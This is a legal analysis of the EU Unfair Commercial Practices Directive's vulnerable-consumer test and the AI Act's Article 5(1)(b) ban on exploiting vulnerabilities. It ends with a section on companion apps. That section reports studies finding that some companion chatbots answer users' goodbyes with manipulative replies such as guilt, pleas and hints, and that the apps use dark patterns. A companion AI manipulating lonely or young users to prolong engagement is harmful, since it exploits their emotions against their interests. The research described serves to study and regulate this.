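# The vulnerable consumer in EU law and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

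## Who counts as a vulnerable consumer in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

In European Union consumer law, a vulnerable consumer is a member of a group that is especially susceptible to a particular sales practice or product because of infirmity, age or credulity. Courts and consumer authorities normally judge a trader's conduct by its likely effect on an "average consumer", an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed and cautious. They consider a vulnerable consumer's point of view instead only under certain conditions, most of which are in Article 5(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses a related idea in its ban on AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

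### What the Directive forbids

The UCPD covers nearly everything a business does in promoting, selling or supplying goods and services to private individuals, from the first advertisement to the handling of a cancellation. It protects only their economic interests. National rules on health, safety or public decency fall outside it, as the European Commission (2016) explained in guidance that it has since replaced. Within the Directive's scope, member states may not give consumers less protection than it requires, and they may adopt stricter rules only for financial services and real estate.

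An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as urging children directly to buy an advertised product. All other practices need a case-by-case judgment. Articles 6 to 9 cover misleading and aggressive practices, and Article 5(2) provides a general test as a fallback. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. Professional diligence is the skill and care that honest market practice or good faith would lead one to expect of a trader. A practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions include buying, paying, keeping a product, giving it up, using a contractual right and deciding to do nothing.

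An authority that wants to stop a practice must show that the practice is likely to affect someone's decision, so it needs to know whose decision to consider. It does not have to show that anyone lost money, or that the trader acted intentionally or carelessly.

### The average consumer and *Compass Banca*

Duivenvoorde (2013), in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, traces the average consumer standard to free-trade cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which developed it largely in response to German practice. German courts had judged advertisements by how a hasty and uncritical customer would understand them, and the resulting bans kept out goods that were lawful elsewhere. The CJEU instead assumed a customer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and the Directive adopted that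 formula.

The average consumer test is not a statistical test, so a judge does not count how many people a practice fooled. *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) reports a Prague court's explanation that the average consumer is not a real person, so nobody can prove directly that a practice influenced them. The court infers the influence from the practice itself, and evidence about real customers can at most support that inference.

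Critics have long objected that real people do not read, compare and remember as the average consumer is assumed to. Italy's Council of State put this objection to the CJEU in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). Between January 2015 and July 2018, the bank had offered personal loans together with insurance against risks not necessarily linked to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers could sign both contracts in one sitting. The Italian competition authority asked for a seven-day gap between the signatures. The bank refused, but offered to contact customers after a week, ask whether they wanted to keep the policy, and pay that week's premium itself. The authority rejected the offer, classed the practice as aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, the Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer should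 reflect research on "bounded rationality", the limits that attention and memory set on decisions.

The CJEU kept its definition of the average consumer and read it generously. "Well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to the details of the particular deal, which the trader has to supply. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases, provided that the bias is likely to affect even such a person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour. Offering the two contracts together to loan applicants was not in itself aggressive, though the Italian court might still find it misleading. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a comment on a European consumer law blog, highlights the circumstances that the Court mentioned on this point, only some of which are psychological in the narrow sense: a loan applicant is usually in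 need, the contracts are complex, the offers arrive together, and time is short.

The standard of proof remains high. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, stress that the risk of a bias is not enough, since a national court must find it "duly established" that the practice distorted behaviour in the specific situation. They expect courts in different countries to apply this standard differently. The ruling still affects the reach of Article 5(3), because a weakness that nearly everyone shares can now count under the ordinary average-consumer test. The Article 5(3) exception is still needed for weaknesses that only some people have.

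### Article 5(3), condition by condition

The exception was added late. According to Duivenvoorde, the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, feared that the average-consumer standard would strip the Directive of its protective character, and the European Parliament agreed. The paragraph they obtained changes only which consumer a practice is judged against. The rest of the test still applies, so a practice is not unfair merely because frail or trusting people come across it.

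The first condition is that the practice is likely to distort the behaviour "only" of a clearly identifiable group. Taken literally, the word would defeat most claims. If a sales pitch misleads many confused elderly people and a few alert forty-year-olds, it does not affect the elderly alone. If it misleads both the elderly and people with a mental illness, neither group would be protected, because the other is also affected. Duivenvoorde therefore reads "only" to mean that this standard is for cases where the practice would not mislead the average consumer. That seems right, since nobody has offered a reason for the literal result.

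The requirement that a group be "clearly identifiable" poses a harder problem. Nobody can say exactly when old age begins, and Ondrejová doubts that any of these groups has clear boundaries. Her example is a chocolate advertisement with cartoon characters, which might appeal to children or to anyone who likes chocolate.

The group must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the underlying product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Vulnerability therefore depends on what is being sold and how. A person dependent on alcohol is vulnerable to advertising for drink but perhaps not to advertising for car insurance. Someone with a disfiguring skin condition may believe claims for a cream that other people would dismiss. Under the Directive, a wheelchair user taking out a mortgage is an average consumer.

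The trader must also have been able to foresee the effect. This standard is objective, so the trader need not have targeted the group, but it protects businesses from liability for effects they could not have foreseen. Ondrejová cites the Commission's 2021 guidance that some extremely naive or ignorant people will misunderstand even an entirely honest offer, and that traders need only take reasonable measures to guard against a disproportionate effect.

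If these conditions are met, the court assesses the practice from the perspective of the group's average member, not its most trusting one. The paragraph also allows ordinary advertising exaggeration that is not meant to be taken literally. Ondrejová gives the example of a slogan about apples keeping the doctor away, which would not lead even a vulnerable consumer to cancel a medical appointment. But whether the members of a group can recognise such exaggeration depends on what makes them vulnerable, and the exception ought to be narrow for young children or people with an intellectual disability.

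Article 5(2)(b) also departs from the average-consumer test. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court uses the average member of that group. The group need not be vulnerable and could be, for example, anglers or accountants. This target-group test depends on whom the trader addressed, while Article 5(3) depends on whom the practice affects. Toy advertisements between children's television programmes fall under the target-group test, so the court need not ask whether the trader could have foreseen their effect on children. Duivenvoorde concluded in 2013 that Article 5(3) adds something only when a trader addresses the general public and the practice affects a vulnerable minority, and he had trouble finding a clear example.

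### Whether the list of grounds is closed

Article 5(3) lists infirmity, age and credulity without presenting them as examples, while Recital 19, in the Directive's explanatory preamble, refers to characteristics "such as" these. The difference matters for people in debt, the recently unemployed, and others whose vulnerability comes from their situation rather than a personal trait.

The guidance that the European Commission adopted on 17 December 2021 follows the recital in treating the list of grounds as open. Ondrejová reports that the Commission calls the listed grounds "indicative only" and applies the concept of vulnerability to a wide range of situations. The law firm Wiggin (2022) highlights the guidance's description of vulnerability as "dynamic and situational". Duivenvoorde also treats the list as open.

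Ondrejová thinks the Directive's list of grounds for vulnerability is closed. She relies on the wording of the article, on the fact that guidance cannot amend a directive, and on full harmonisation. On her third argument, national courts may not invent new grounds because member states may not go beyond the Directive. The first two arguments have force, and a recital cannot override an article either. The third is weaker, because full harmonisation stops a national court from adding to the Directive but does not settle what the Directive already contains. If the list is open, a court that protects a debtor as a vulnerable consumer is applying the Directive as it stands.

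The two camps differ less in practice than in principle. Ondrejová treats the list as closed but reads its categories broadly. Her examples of infirmity or credulity include the bereaved, passengers stranded at an airport, the owner of a sick pet dealing with a vet, a householder whose boiler has failed in winter, and the unemployed, who may believe a job offer too readily. The Commission illustrates credulity with a website selling a supposedly winning lottery ticket, which the trader knows will attract people in debt. A closed list mainly excludes separate grounds, such as financial distress or "digital vulnerability", for someone who otherwise has the judgment of an average consumer.

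### A lucky charm by post

Suppose a company posts a letter to every household in a city. For €49 it offers a brass charm and states that the wearer's money troubles will end within thirty days. (Had it falsely promised to cure an illness, the annex of banned practices would dispose of the matter without any yardstick.)

The company has no basis for its promise. A court can require it to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if it produces none, so the breach of professional diligence is easy to establish. Distortion of consumers' behaviour is harder to establish, because the average consumer does not believe that a piece of brass can pay off debts and throws the letter away. The letter changes no transactional decision, so under the average-consumer test the mailing is lawful even though its central claim is false. *Compass Banca* does not help the authority,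 because the CJEU repeated in that case that a practice escapes the ban if it is likely "only to mislead a very credulous or naïve consumer" (English wording as quoted in Luzak (2025), *European "consumer" notion*).

The same letter is assessed differently under Article 5(3). The people who answer it believe that objects can carry luck, and the company could foresee this because its business depends on their replies. The average member of that group may well send €49 that they would otherwise have kept, so the letter is likely to distort their economic behaviour. The exception for exaggeration does not protect the company, because a thirty-day deadline invites readers to take the claim literally. A card reading "a little luck for your pocket" might fall within the exception.

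The requirement that the group be "clearly identifiable" is the definition's weak point. If the group consists of whoever is credulous enough to believe a misleading letter, the definition is circular. Duivenvoorde criticises credulity in general on this ground, because unlike age or illness it does not explain why people are vulnerable and so could describe any set of victims. An authority would do better to identify the group by an independent characteristic, such as debt. Sex would be a poor choice, because in a British survey that Duivenvoorde discusses, women fell for clairvoyants' mailings significantly more often than men, but men fell more often for high-risk investment schemes.

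If the company instead bought a list of people who had answered clairvoyants' letters before, and wrote only to them, it would be directing its practice at a particular group, and the target-group test would apply. The case would be easier to prove than one against a company that writes to everybody, because the authority would not need to show that the effect is confined to the group, that it stems from one of the three grounds, or that the company could foresee it.

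The Directive leaves the validity of a buyer's contract to national law. Ondrejová cites a 2011 German judgment in which the court accepted that people may agree to pay for magical services whose effects cannot be demonstrated scientifically.

### What courts have made of it

The clearest national rulings that Ondrejová collects concern illness. In January 2014 the Czech Supreme Administrative Court held that courts must allow for the weaker critical judgment of sick people when an advertisement promises them a cure. In July it added that the average person with a disease is more likely than a healthy person to believe a claim about treating it. In 2015 the same court found that people arranging a relative's funeral usually lack information and that their capacity to decide is significantly impaired. The UCPD also has a separate rule on traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune. In 2014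 a Prague court considered a sales event whose organiser had promised visitors three large salamis and a neck of pork but did not provide them. The court thought the promise was enough to sway a consumer's decision, and observed that people at such events tend to believe wholly unrealistic claims.

The EU-level cases on her list are weaker support because neither applies Article 5(3). In *Buet* (1989), decided sixteen years before the Directive was adopted, the CJEU recognised that people trying to catch up on their education are especially vulnerable to sellers of teaching material. In *McDonagh* (2013), a case about an airline's duties to its passengers, it recognised the vulnerability of passengers stranded at an airport.

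Other courts have reached protective results without paying much attention to which consumer benchmark they applied. Duivenvoorde points to an English judgment of 2011, a Dutch one of 2009 and Italian decisions on health-related advertising. He found that when judges or officials felt a trader was exploiting a weakness, they tended to presume an effect on the average consumer, even where most consumers would not have been influenced. He concedes that this approach fits the Directive's wording badly but thinks it is necessary. Some of the relevant decisions therefore do not cite Article 5(3) as their ground, so vulnerability matters more often than the case law suggests.

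### Groups as a stand-in for vulnerability

Marketing scholars had meanwhile moved away from defining vulnerability by lists of groups. Baker, Gentry and Rittenburg argued in the *Journal of Macromarketing* in 2005, the year of the Directive, that consumer vulnerability is "multidimensional, context specific, and does not have to be enduring". On this view, anyone can become vulnerable for a time, as a confident buyer may in the month after a divorce. Vulnerability also depends on what is being bought, so an eighty-year-old may never be vulnerable when buying shoes.

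Duivenvoorde applies that literature to the Directive and first distinguishes three meanings of "vulnerable". A person may be less able to see through a practice. They may encounter it more often, like a pensioner who is at home when the doorstep seller calls. Or they may suffer more from it, as a poor borrower does from a bad loan. The tests in Article 5 concern only ability, because they are about how someone understands and reacts to a practice. Yet the Commission's early guidance gave the example of a false claim that a holiday resort has wheelchair access. This particularly harms disabled customers, though they are no worse than anyone else at judging the claim.

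He then looks at whether the listed groups are less able than other consumers. The evidence is good for young children, who begin to understand at about seven or eight that advertising tries to persuade, and become sceptical of its tactics from about eleven. Teenagers reason much as adults do but have weaker impulse control and little experience of buying, so "age" covers different problems even among under-eighteens.

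The evidence on whether older people are more vulnerable is mixed. In experiments, they process information more slowly and have more trouble ignoring what is irrelevant. Some are isolated, and isolated people may listen to a salesman because they want company. But Duivenvoorde also compares four surveys of people's experience of scams and other unfair practices, which consumer authorities in Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada commissioned between 2006 and 2008. In three of them, older people were victims less often than other age groups, and the Dutch survey found no link with age. Low income, little education and lower social class were associated with slightly more victimisation in the surveys that examined them, but the Directive does not include any of these among its grounds of vulnerability.

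Surveys of this kind rely on self-reporting, and the British researchers suspected that older victims under-reported. The surveys also predate most personalised selling online. Even so, they make it hard to defend old age as a proxy for poor judgment. Duivenvoorde says age is at best a rough indicator of the real causes, such as cognitive decline or isolation. Those causes also occur in people who belong to no listed group, and there is little reason to give a lonely widow of eighty a protection that an equally lonely man of forty lacks. He suggests that courts focus less on classifying victims and more on whether the trader exploited a weakness.

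### Digital vulnerability and the reply to it

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) go much further and argue that vulnerability in digital markets is "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to imbalances of power. They call it architectural, because the seller designs the environment in which the customer decides; relational, because the seller has a continuing relationship with the customer; and data-driven, because the seller collects data from that relationship. A shop assistant has to guess when a customer is tired or anxious, whereas an online seller can test thousands of screens to learn which ones work on which customers, and may create weaknesses as well as find them. The group that Article 5(3) requires may then never exist, because the system has targeted individuals one by one. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* also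 finds significant barriers in EU consumer law to dealing with personalised selling.

Others object that a category covering every consumer gives no one special protection. Ondrejová notes that the Directive requires a consumer to be "particularly" vulnerable. On her reading, any consumer may be vulnerable at some time, but the stricter standard applies only to those who are more vulnerable than the rest. She adds that traders and authorities need to know in advance which standard applies, and that an open-ended concept will lead to different results in different countries. Duivenvoorde criticises the group approach but saw the same danger in a loose reading of Article 5(3), because somebody will misunderstand almost any advertisement, and if that person sets the standard, advertising to a mass audience becomes practically impossible.

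This objection to stretching Article 5(3) succeeds, but for a simpler reason than legal certainty. If every consumer is vulnerable, the average member of the vulnerable group is the average consumer, and a practice that affects everybody cannot affect "only" a group. The objection does not refute the factual claim of Helberger and colleagues, however. If online design can overpower people of ordinary caution, courts should correct their picture of the average consumer rather than stretch the exception in Article 5(3).

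*Compass Banca* partly opens that route by allowing an authority to argue that a design would distort the choice of a reasonably careful person. As Hinrichs and De Hert note, the CJEU did not adopt the idea of universal vulnerability or address the Italian court's remark that consumers need more protection in modern markets. The authority must still establish the distortion for the specific practice, which is a heavy burden when the interface differs between customers and the trader holds the records of what each one saw.

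## The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, is one of the AI Act's few outright bans on AI practices. It protects individuals as well as groups, so it is better suited than the UCPD to systems that treat every customer differently. It also protects people in any role, not only as consumers, and covers harm to health as well as financial loss. But it applies only if the harm is significant, a threshold that the UCPD does not have.

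The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or the Guidelines, give the most detailed interpretation of the ban. They are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission wants authorities to read all the bans in Article 5 narrowly, since breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

### From the 2021 draft to the final text

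The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, covered much less. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reproduces its wording, which protected only groups that were vulnerable because of "age, physical or mental disability". A system had to exploit the vulnerability "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, which made intent a requirement, and the resulting harm had to be physical or psychological. A lender who drove poor families further into debt would easily have escaped the ban, because the draft covered neither poverty nor financial loss and the lender could say that it had only meant to sell loans.

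By 2023, the draft protected "a person or a specific group of persons". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommended separate provisions for individuals and groups, arguing that exploiting a group can amount to discrimination and so calls for different remedies. The legislators kept both in one provision.

The final text adds people in "a specific social or economic situation" to the draft's list. It also replaces "in order to" with "with the objective, or the effect, of", so a system can break the rule even if nobody intended it to distort behaviour. Financial and economic harm now count too, but harm of any kind has to be significant, which the draft did not require.

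### Which systems and which weaknesses

An authority has to establish four things: that someone marketed or used an AI system, that the system exploited a listed vulnerability, that the exploitation distorted behaviour or was meant to, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to. A plausible causal chain must connect the last three.

The Commission's example of exploiting poverty is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in low-income postcodes and are in a dire financial situation. Suppose a lender offers €600 for one month at a charge of €150, and borrowers who cannot repay may pay the charge again to postpone repayment by another month. After six months, a borrower who keeps postponing has paid €900 and still owes the original €600. To find customers, the lender rents an AI tool from an advertising firm. The tool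 selects households by postcode and by signs of financial trouble, such as searches for help with the rent.

The condition about marketing or use is easily met here. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it professionally, and either can break the ban. The lender is a deployer and remains responsible even if its contract with the advertising firm forbids this use. Under the Guidelines, the advertising firm, as provider, should also build in proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the lender delivered leaflets to the same homes without using AI, only the UCPD and financial regulation would apply.

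The Act does not define "vulnerabilities". The Commission takes the word to cover cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility if they result from the person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It treats those three grounds as a closed list. To "exploit" a vulnerability means to objectively make use of it in a harmful way.

The Commission gives two examples for age: a toy that praises children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a scam aimed at older people whose cognitive capacity has declined. It writes that older people "might" have such difficulties, and this caution is justified, since older people in the surveys were victims of unfair selling less often than others. Its example for disability is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. An app does not exploit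 disabled people merely because they cannot use it.

*The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (Galli and Novelli, 2024) finds that the Act's text does not settle whether the ban covers only systems that detect and use a person's vulnerability, or also systems that harm vulnerable people without taking it into account. It contrasts an advertising platform that detects money trouble and then bombards the user with payday loans with a health service that recommends expensive treatment without considering what patients can afford. Both may ruin a poor person, but only the platform uses the person's poverty. The Guidelines, which appeared later, mostly adopt the narrower view. A system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, but it does if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that serious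 harm is likely, and does nothing.

In the loan example the tool looks for distress, so it satisfies even the narrow view. Using the postcode is no defence for the lender, because the Commission accepts postcodes as a proxy for poverty where the two closely correlate. The Commission does exclude targeting by broad variables such as a person's model of phone, the size of their city or their travel habits. This distinction will be hard to maintain, since a model can combine dozens of variables that reveal little individually into an accurate guess at who is desperate. It would make more sense to judge the targeting by whom the combined score picks out.

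### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

The Commission draws on the UCPD to interpret material distortion, calling the Directive "a valid source of inspiration". It justifies this on the ground that the AI Act aims to complement the Directive. It adopts the Directive's rule that a likely effect on behaviour is enough, and its test of the average member of the targeted group. But it allows an exception that the UCPD's tests lack. An authority may examine the effect on a specific individual where manipulation is so personalised that an average is of little use.

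Advertising is not exploitative in itself, so it would not be enough for the authority in the loan case to show that poor people saw an advertisement and borrowed. The authority might also show that the offer arrived on the day the rent was due, and that people in serious debt would otherwise have asked the landlord for time. It would not have to prove separately that the advertisement appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) omits that phrase because, according to the Commission, the listed vulnerabilities already reduce this ability.

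Whether harm is significant depends on the facts. The Commission derives several factors from other areas of EU law:

- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine;
- the context and the cumulative effect of repeated acts;
- its scale and intensity;
- how vulnerable the affected people are;
- how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant harm, although a harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child. A single €150 charge might not be significant harm for an adult borrower either. Six charges and a debt that has not shrunk probably are, because the losses accumulate and the household has no savings to absorb them.

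Small losses do not fall under the ban just because many people suffer them. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but adds that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A system that took €20 from each of a million poor households would probably fall outside the ban. Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, sees a particular difficulty in harm that is slight for each person but large for the group.

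The authority must also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The Guidelines recommend openness about how the system works, user controls, compliance with other laws, and good industry practice. Harm does not count if the company could neither foresee nor control its cause, for example if events in a user's private life lead to depression. The lender could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because its income depends on borrowers who cannot repay. It would have a better defence if it had checked what applicants could afford and capped the number of renewals.

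This restores part of what the legislators removed when they deleted "in order to". An authority need not prove intent, but a careful company whose system still does harm has a good chance of escaping the ban. The article itself mentions no preventive measures; the Commission reads them into the words "reasonably likely". Bello y Villarino asks how much testing is enough before release and who has to produce the evidence. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines answers these questions.

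### Why loneliness falls outside

The third ground, "a specific social or economic situation", is the vaguest. Recital 29 of the Act gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. Under the Guidelines, "specific" refers to a legal status or to membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, not to something unique to one individual. The Commission mainly has in mind stable, long-term characteristics, but accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may qualify.

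The Commission then excludes "grievances or loneliness that may be experienced by any person", because these are not specific "from a socio-economic perspective". ("Grievances" normally means complaints, but next to loneliness the drafters may have meant grief.) It adds that the manipulation ban may cover the exploitation of such states. Loneliness alone is therefore not a ground of protection under Article 5(1)(b), and a lonely adult who belongs to no listed group falls outside it. A lonely child or a lonely person with a disability can still rely on Article 5(1)(b) if the system exploits a vulnerability that results from their age or disability.

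The Commission's reasons for excluding loneliness are weak. Anyone can lose a job or fall into debt, yet the Commission is willing to protect the unemployed and the over-indebted. Its argument therefore depends on the word "socio-economic", which is not in the article. The article protects people in a specific social *or* economic situation, and living alone without friends or family is a social situation in the ordinary sense. A court could reasonably protect people in severe, lasting isolation without covering passing loneliness. However, isolation is not a legal status and has no clear boundary, and the Commission's preference for a narrow reading counts against adding it to a ban with such heavy fines.

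### What the manipulation ban requires instead

Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, whatever their age or circumstances. It has the same requirements as Article 5(1)(b) for a marketed or used AI system and for significant harm, but the system must also use a particular kind of technique, which must distort behaviour in the UCPD's full sense by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.

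The article lists three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The Commission includes in this category messages tailored to an individual's weaknesses and manipulative behaviour that a system has learned from its training data without anyone intending it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's occasional factual errors do not normally qualify if the provider has warned users and installed safeguards.

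If a practice could fall under both bans, the Commission looks at its dominant aspect. Targeting a listed group points to the exploitation ban, while the manipulation ban is the better fit for a trick that would work on anybody. For a lonely adult, the manipulation ban is harder to apply because the authority has to identify a technique and show an appreciable impairment, neither of which the exploitation ban requires. The two bans are easy to confuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, also lists the manipulation ban's techniques among the conditions of the exploitation ban on its page *Prohibited practices*.

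### Can a conversation with a machine be a "social situation"?

Some scholars would read the third ground more broadly. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, would include people on lower incomes, migrants, and linguistic, political and sexual minorities. It says that, unless courts stretch the words "specific social situation", those left out include victims of gender-based violence, employees, gamblers, people addicted to social media, and patients without a disability.

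Galli and Novelli interpret the article's terms most broadly. They argue that the Act overlooks a kind of vulnerability present in every interaction between a person and an AI system. Its degree depends on the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomously it acts, how it communicates and what it looks like. A virtual therapist, for example, may encourage emotional dependence that a spreadsheet assistant does not. To bring this vulnerability under the article, they draw on social psychology, which describes a social situation by features such as the participants' goals and roles, the rules, the setting and the language. On this view, a conversation between a user and an AI companion is also a social situation, because it has roles, goals and a setting. Companies would then have to examine the weaknesses that their own designs create, and might have to monitor them continuously.

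The wording of the ban is against this. If using an AI system were itself a "specific social situation", every user would be in one. The word "specific" would be redundant, and there would have been little reason to list age and disability. The recital's examples are all social positions that people are in before they use an AI system. Article 7 also shows that the legislators knew how to describe vulnerability within a relationship. When the Commission updates the Act's list of high-risk systems, which are legal but strictly regulated, it must consider whether people are vulnerable "in relation to the deployer" for reasons such as status, authority or knowledge. The Oxford University Press post suggests that Article 5 has no similar language because a ban must be clear and foreseeable, whereas Article 7 only instructs the regulator.

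A narrower version is more defensible. Months of dependence on one companion is a situation that only some users are in, and the recital's examples are not exhaustive. A court could accept this version without making the rest of the list redundant, but it would have to depart from the Guidelines, because such a user neither has a special legal status nor belongs to a recognised vulnerable group.

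Bello y Villarino also interprets the ban broadly, but on different grounds. He would apply it to a mixture of personality traits, past addictions and cognitive differences that makes someone vulnerable at a given moment, and suggests that a system might break the ban by using the anniversary of a relative's death to sell certain services. He relies partly on the EU directive on accessible products, whose preamble mentions people with "functional limitations", including pregnant women and travellers with luggage. But Recital 29 of the AI Act cites the directive only for its definition of disability, which requires a long-term impairment.

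In *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, Rebrean and Malgieri (2025) find the references to vulnerability throughout the Act fragmented and ambiguous. They draw on vulnerability theory to propose a multi-layered framework for interpreting them. According to Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025), the framework may guide how both the prohibitions and the rules for high-risk systems are applied. It could help an authority judge how vulnerable a poor or elderly person is in a particular setting, but it could not by itself add a ground that Article 5 leaves out. The legal blog Transformative Private Law is more sceptical, and uses the AI Act as an example of how the word "vulnerability" can hint at harm while giving courts little to apply.

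### Fines and enforcement

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025. Member states also had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on product safety and now on AI. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts in the table instead of the higher.

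| | Vulnerable consumers (Article 5(3) UCPD) | Exploitation ban (Article 5(1)(b) AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Consumers in a clearly identifiable group, vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity | Anyone vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| What behaviour counts | Transactional decisions | Any behaviour, commercial or not |
| Harm required | None beyond the likely distortion of economic behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
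| Whose perspective | The group's average member | The targeted group's average member or, for personalised practices, the individual |
| Who enforces | National consumer authorities and courts | National market surveillance authorities |
| Maximum fine | Set by national law; in coordinated cross-border cases the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

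One practice can break both EU consumer law and the AI Act, and authorities may act under each. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited.

Bello y Villarino doubts that these authorities can monitor thousands of systems, because personalised advertisements disappear quickly and only their targets see them. He describes the Australian Ad Observatory, a project in which Facebook users donated the advertisements they had been shown. The researchers found promotions for an offshore casino, although Australian law forbids both the service and its advertising.

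He proposes using private lawsuits to alert regulators, modelled on a Spanish usury law of 1908 that is still in force. Under that law, a court annuls a loan if its interest is far above the normal rate and disproportionate, and the borrower accepted it out of distress, inexperience or limited mental capacity. The borrower then repays only the principal, and a lender that has three or more contracts annulled in this way also pays a fine. Borrowers in the postcode example could bring such claims without knowing that an algorithm had chosen them. A market surveillance authority could use the judgments to decide where to look and as good evidence of distress and financial loss. To prove exploitation by an AI system, the authority would still need the advertising firm's records of how the tool selected the borrowers.

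## Companion apps and their lonely or young users

Companion apps attract both children and lonely adults, whom the AI Act treats very differently. Children's age is a listed vulnerability, but the Guidelines leave lonely adults out of the exploitation ban. The best-known app is Replika, from the American company Luka. It has about 40 million users worldwide, according to BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations. Character.AI, where people talk to characters created by other users, has about 20 million users a month. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions, so authorities must rely on general laws.

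Many users take these relationships seriously. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that an earlier study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Children also confide in chatbots that are not sold as companions. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

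### How the apps work and earn money

A large language model generates the companion's replies. The app gives the model a character, often with a face and a voice, and stores facts about the user so that later replies can mention, for example, yesterday's exam. Companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when people keep using the app.

On Replika, the user designs an animated figure, which is shown in a furnished room. The figure can be a friend for free, but making it a girlfriend, husband, sibling or mentor costs money, as do selfies, voice messages and sexual content. Users buy clothes and personality traits for it with gems or coins, which the app also hands out as daily rewards. Every message earns points towards a higher level, and longer and bolder messages earn more. A "diary" describes what the character supposedly did and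 thought while the user was away.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika and four similar apps in November 2025. On each app, one researcher followed a script that covered signing up, trying the free features, subscribing and cancelling. Other team members then searched the recordings for "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, and counted 276. Replika had the most in both main categories, with 26 cases of unclear, missing or false information and 24 of lopsided or restricted choices. Its companion also appears behind the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys it something.

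Such counts show what a new user encounters but don't measure how users react. The annotators also disagreed about whether some designs were dark patterns or ordinary marketing.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was more than half among the longest conversations. The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before saying goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

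On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. There were no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a well-being service.

In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

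| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint at something still to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

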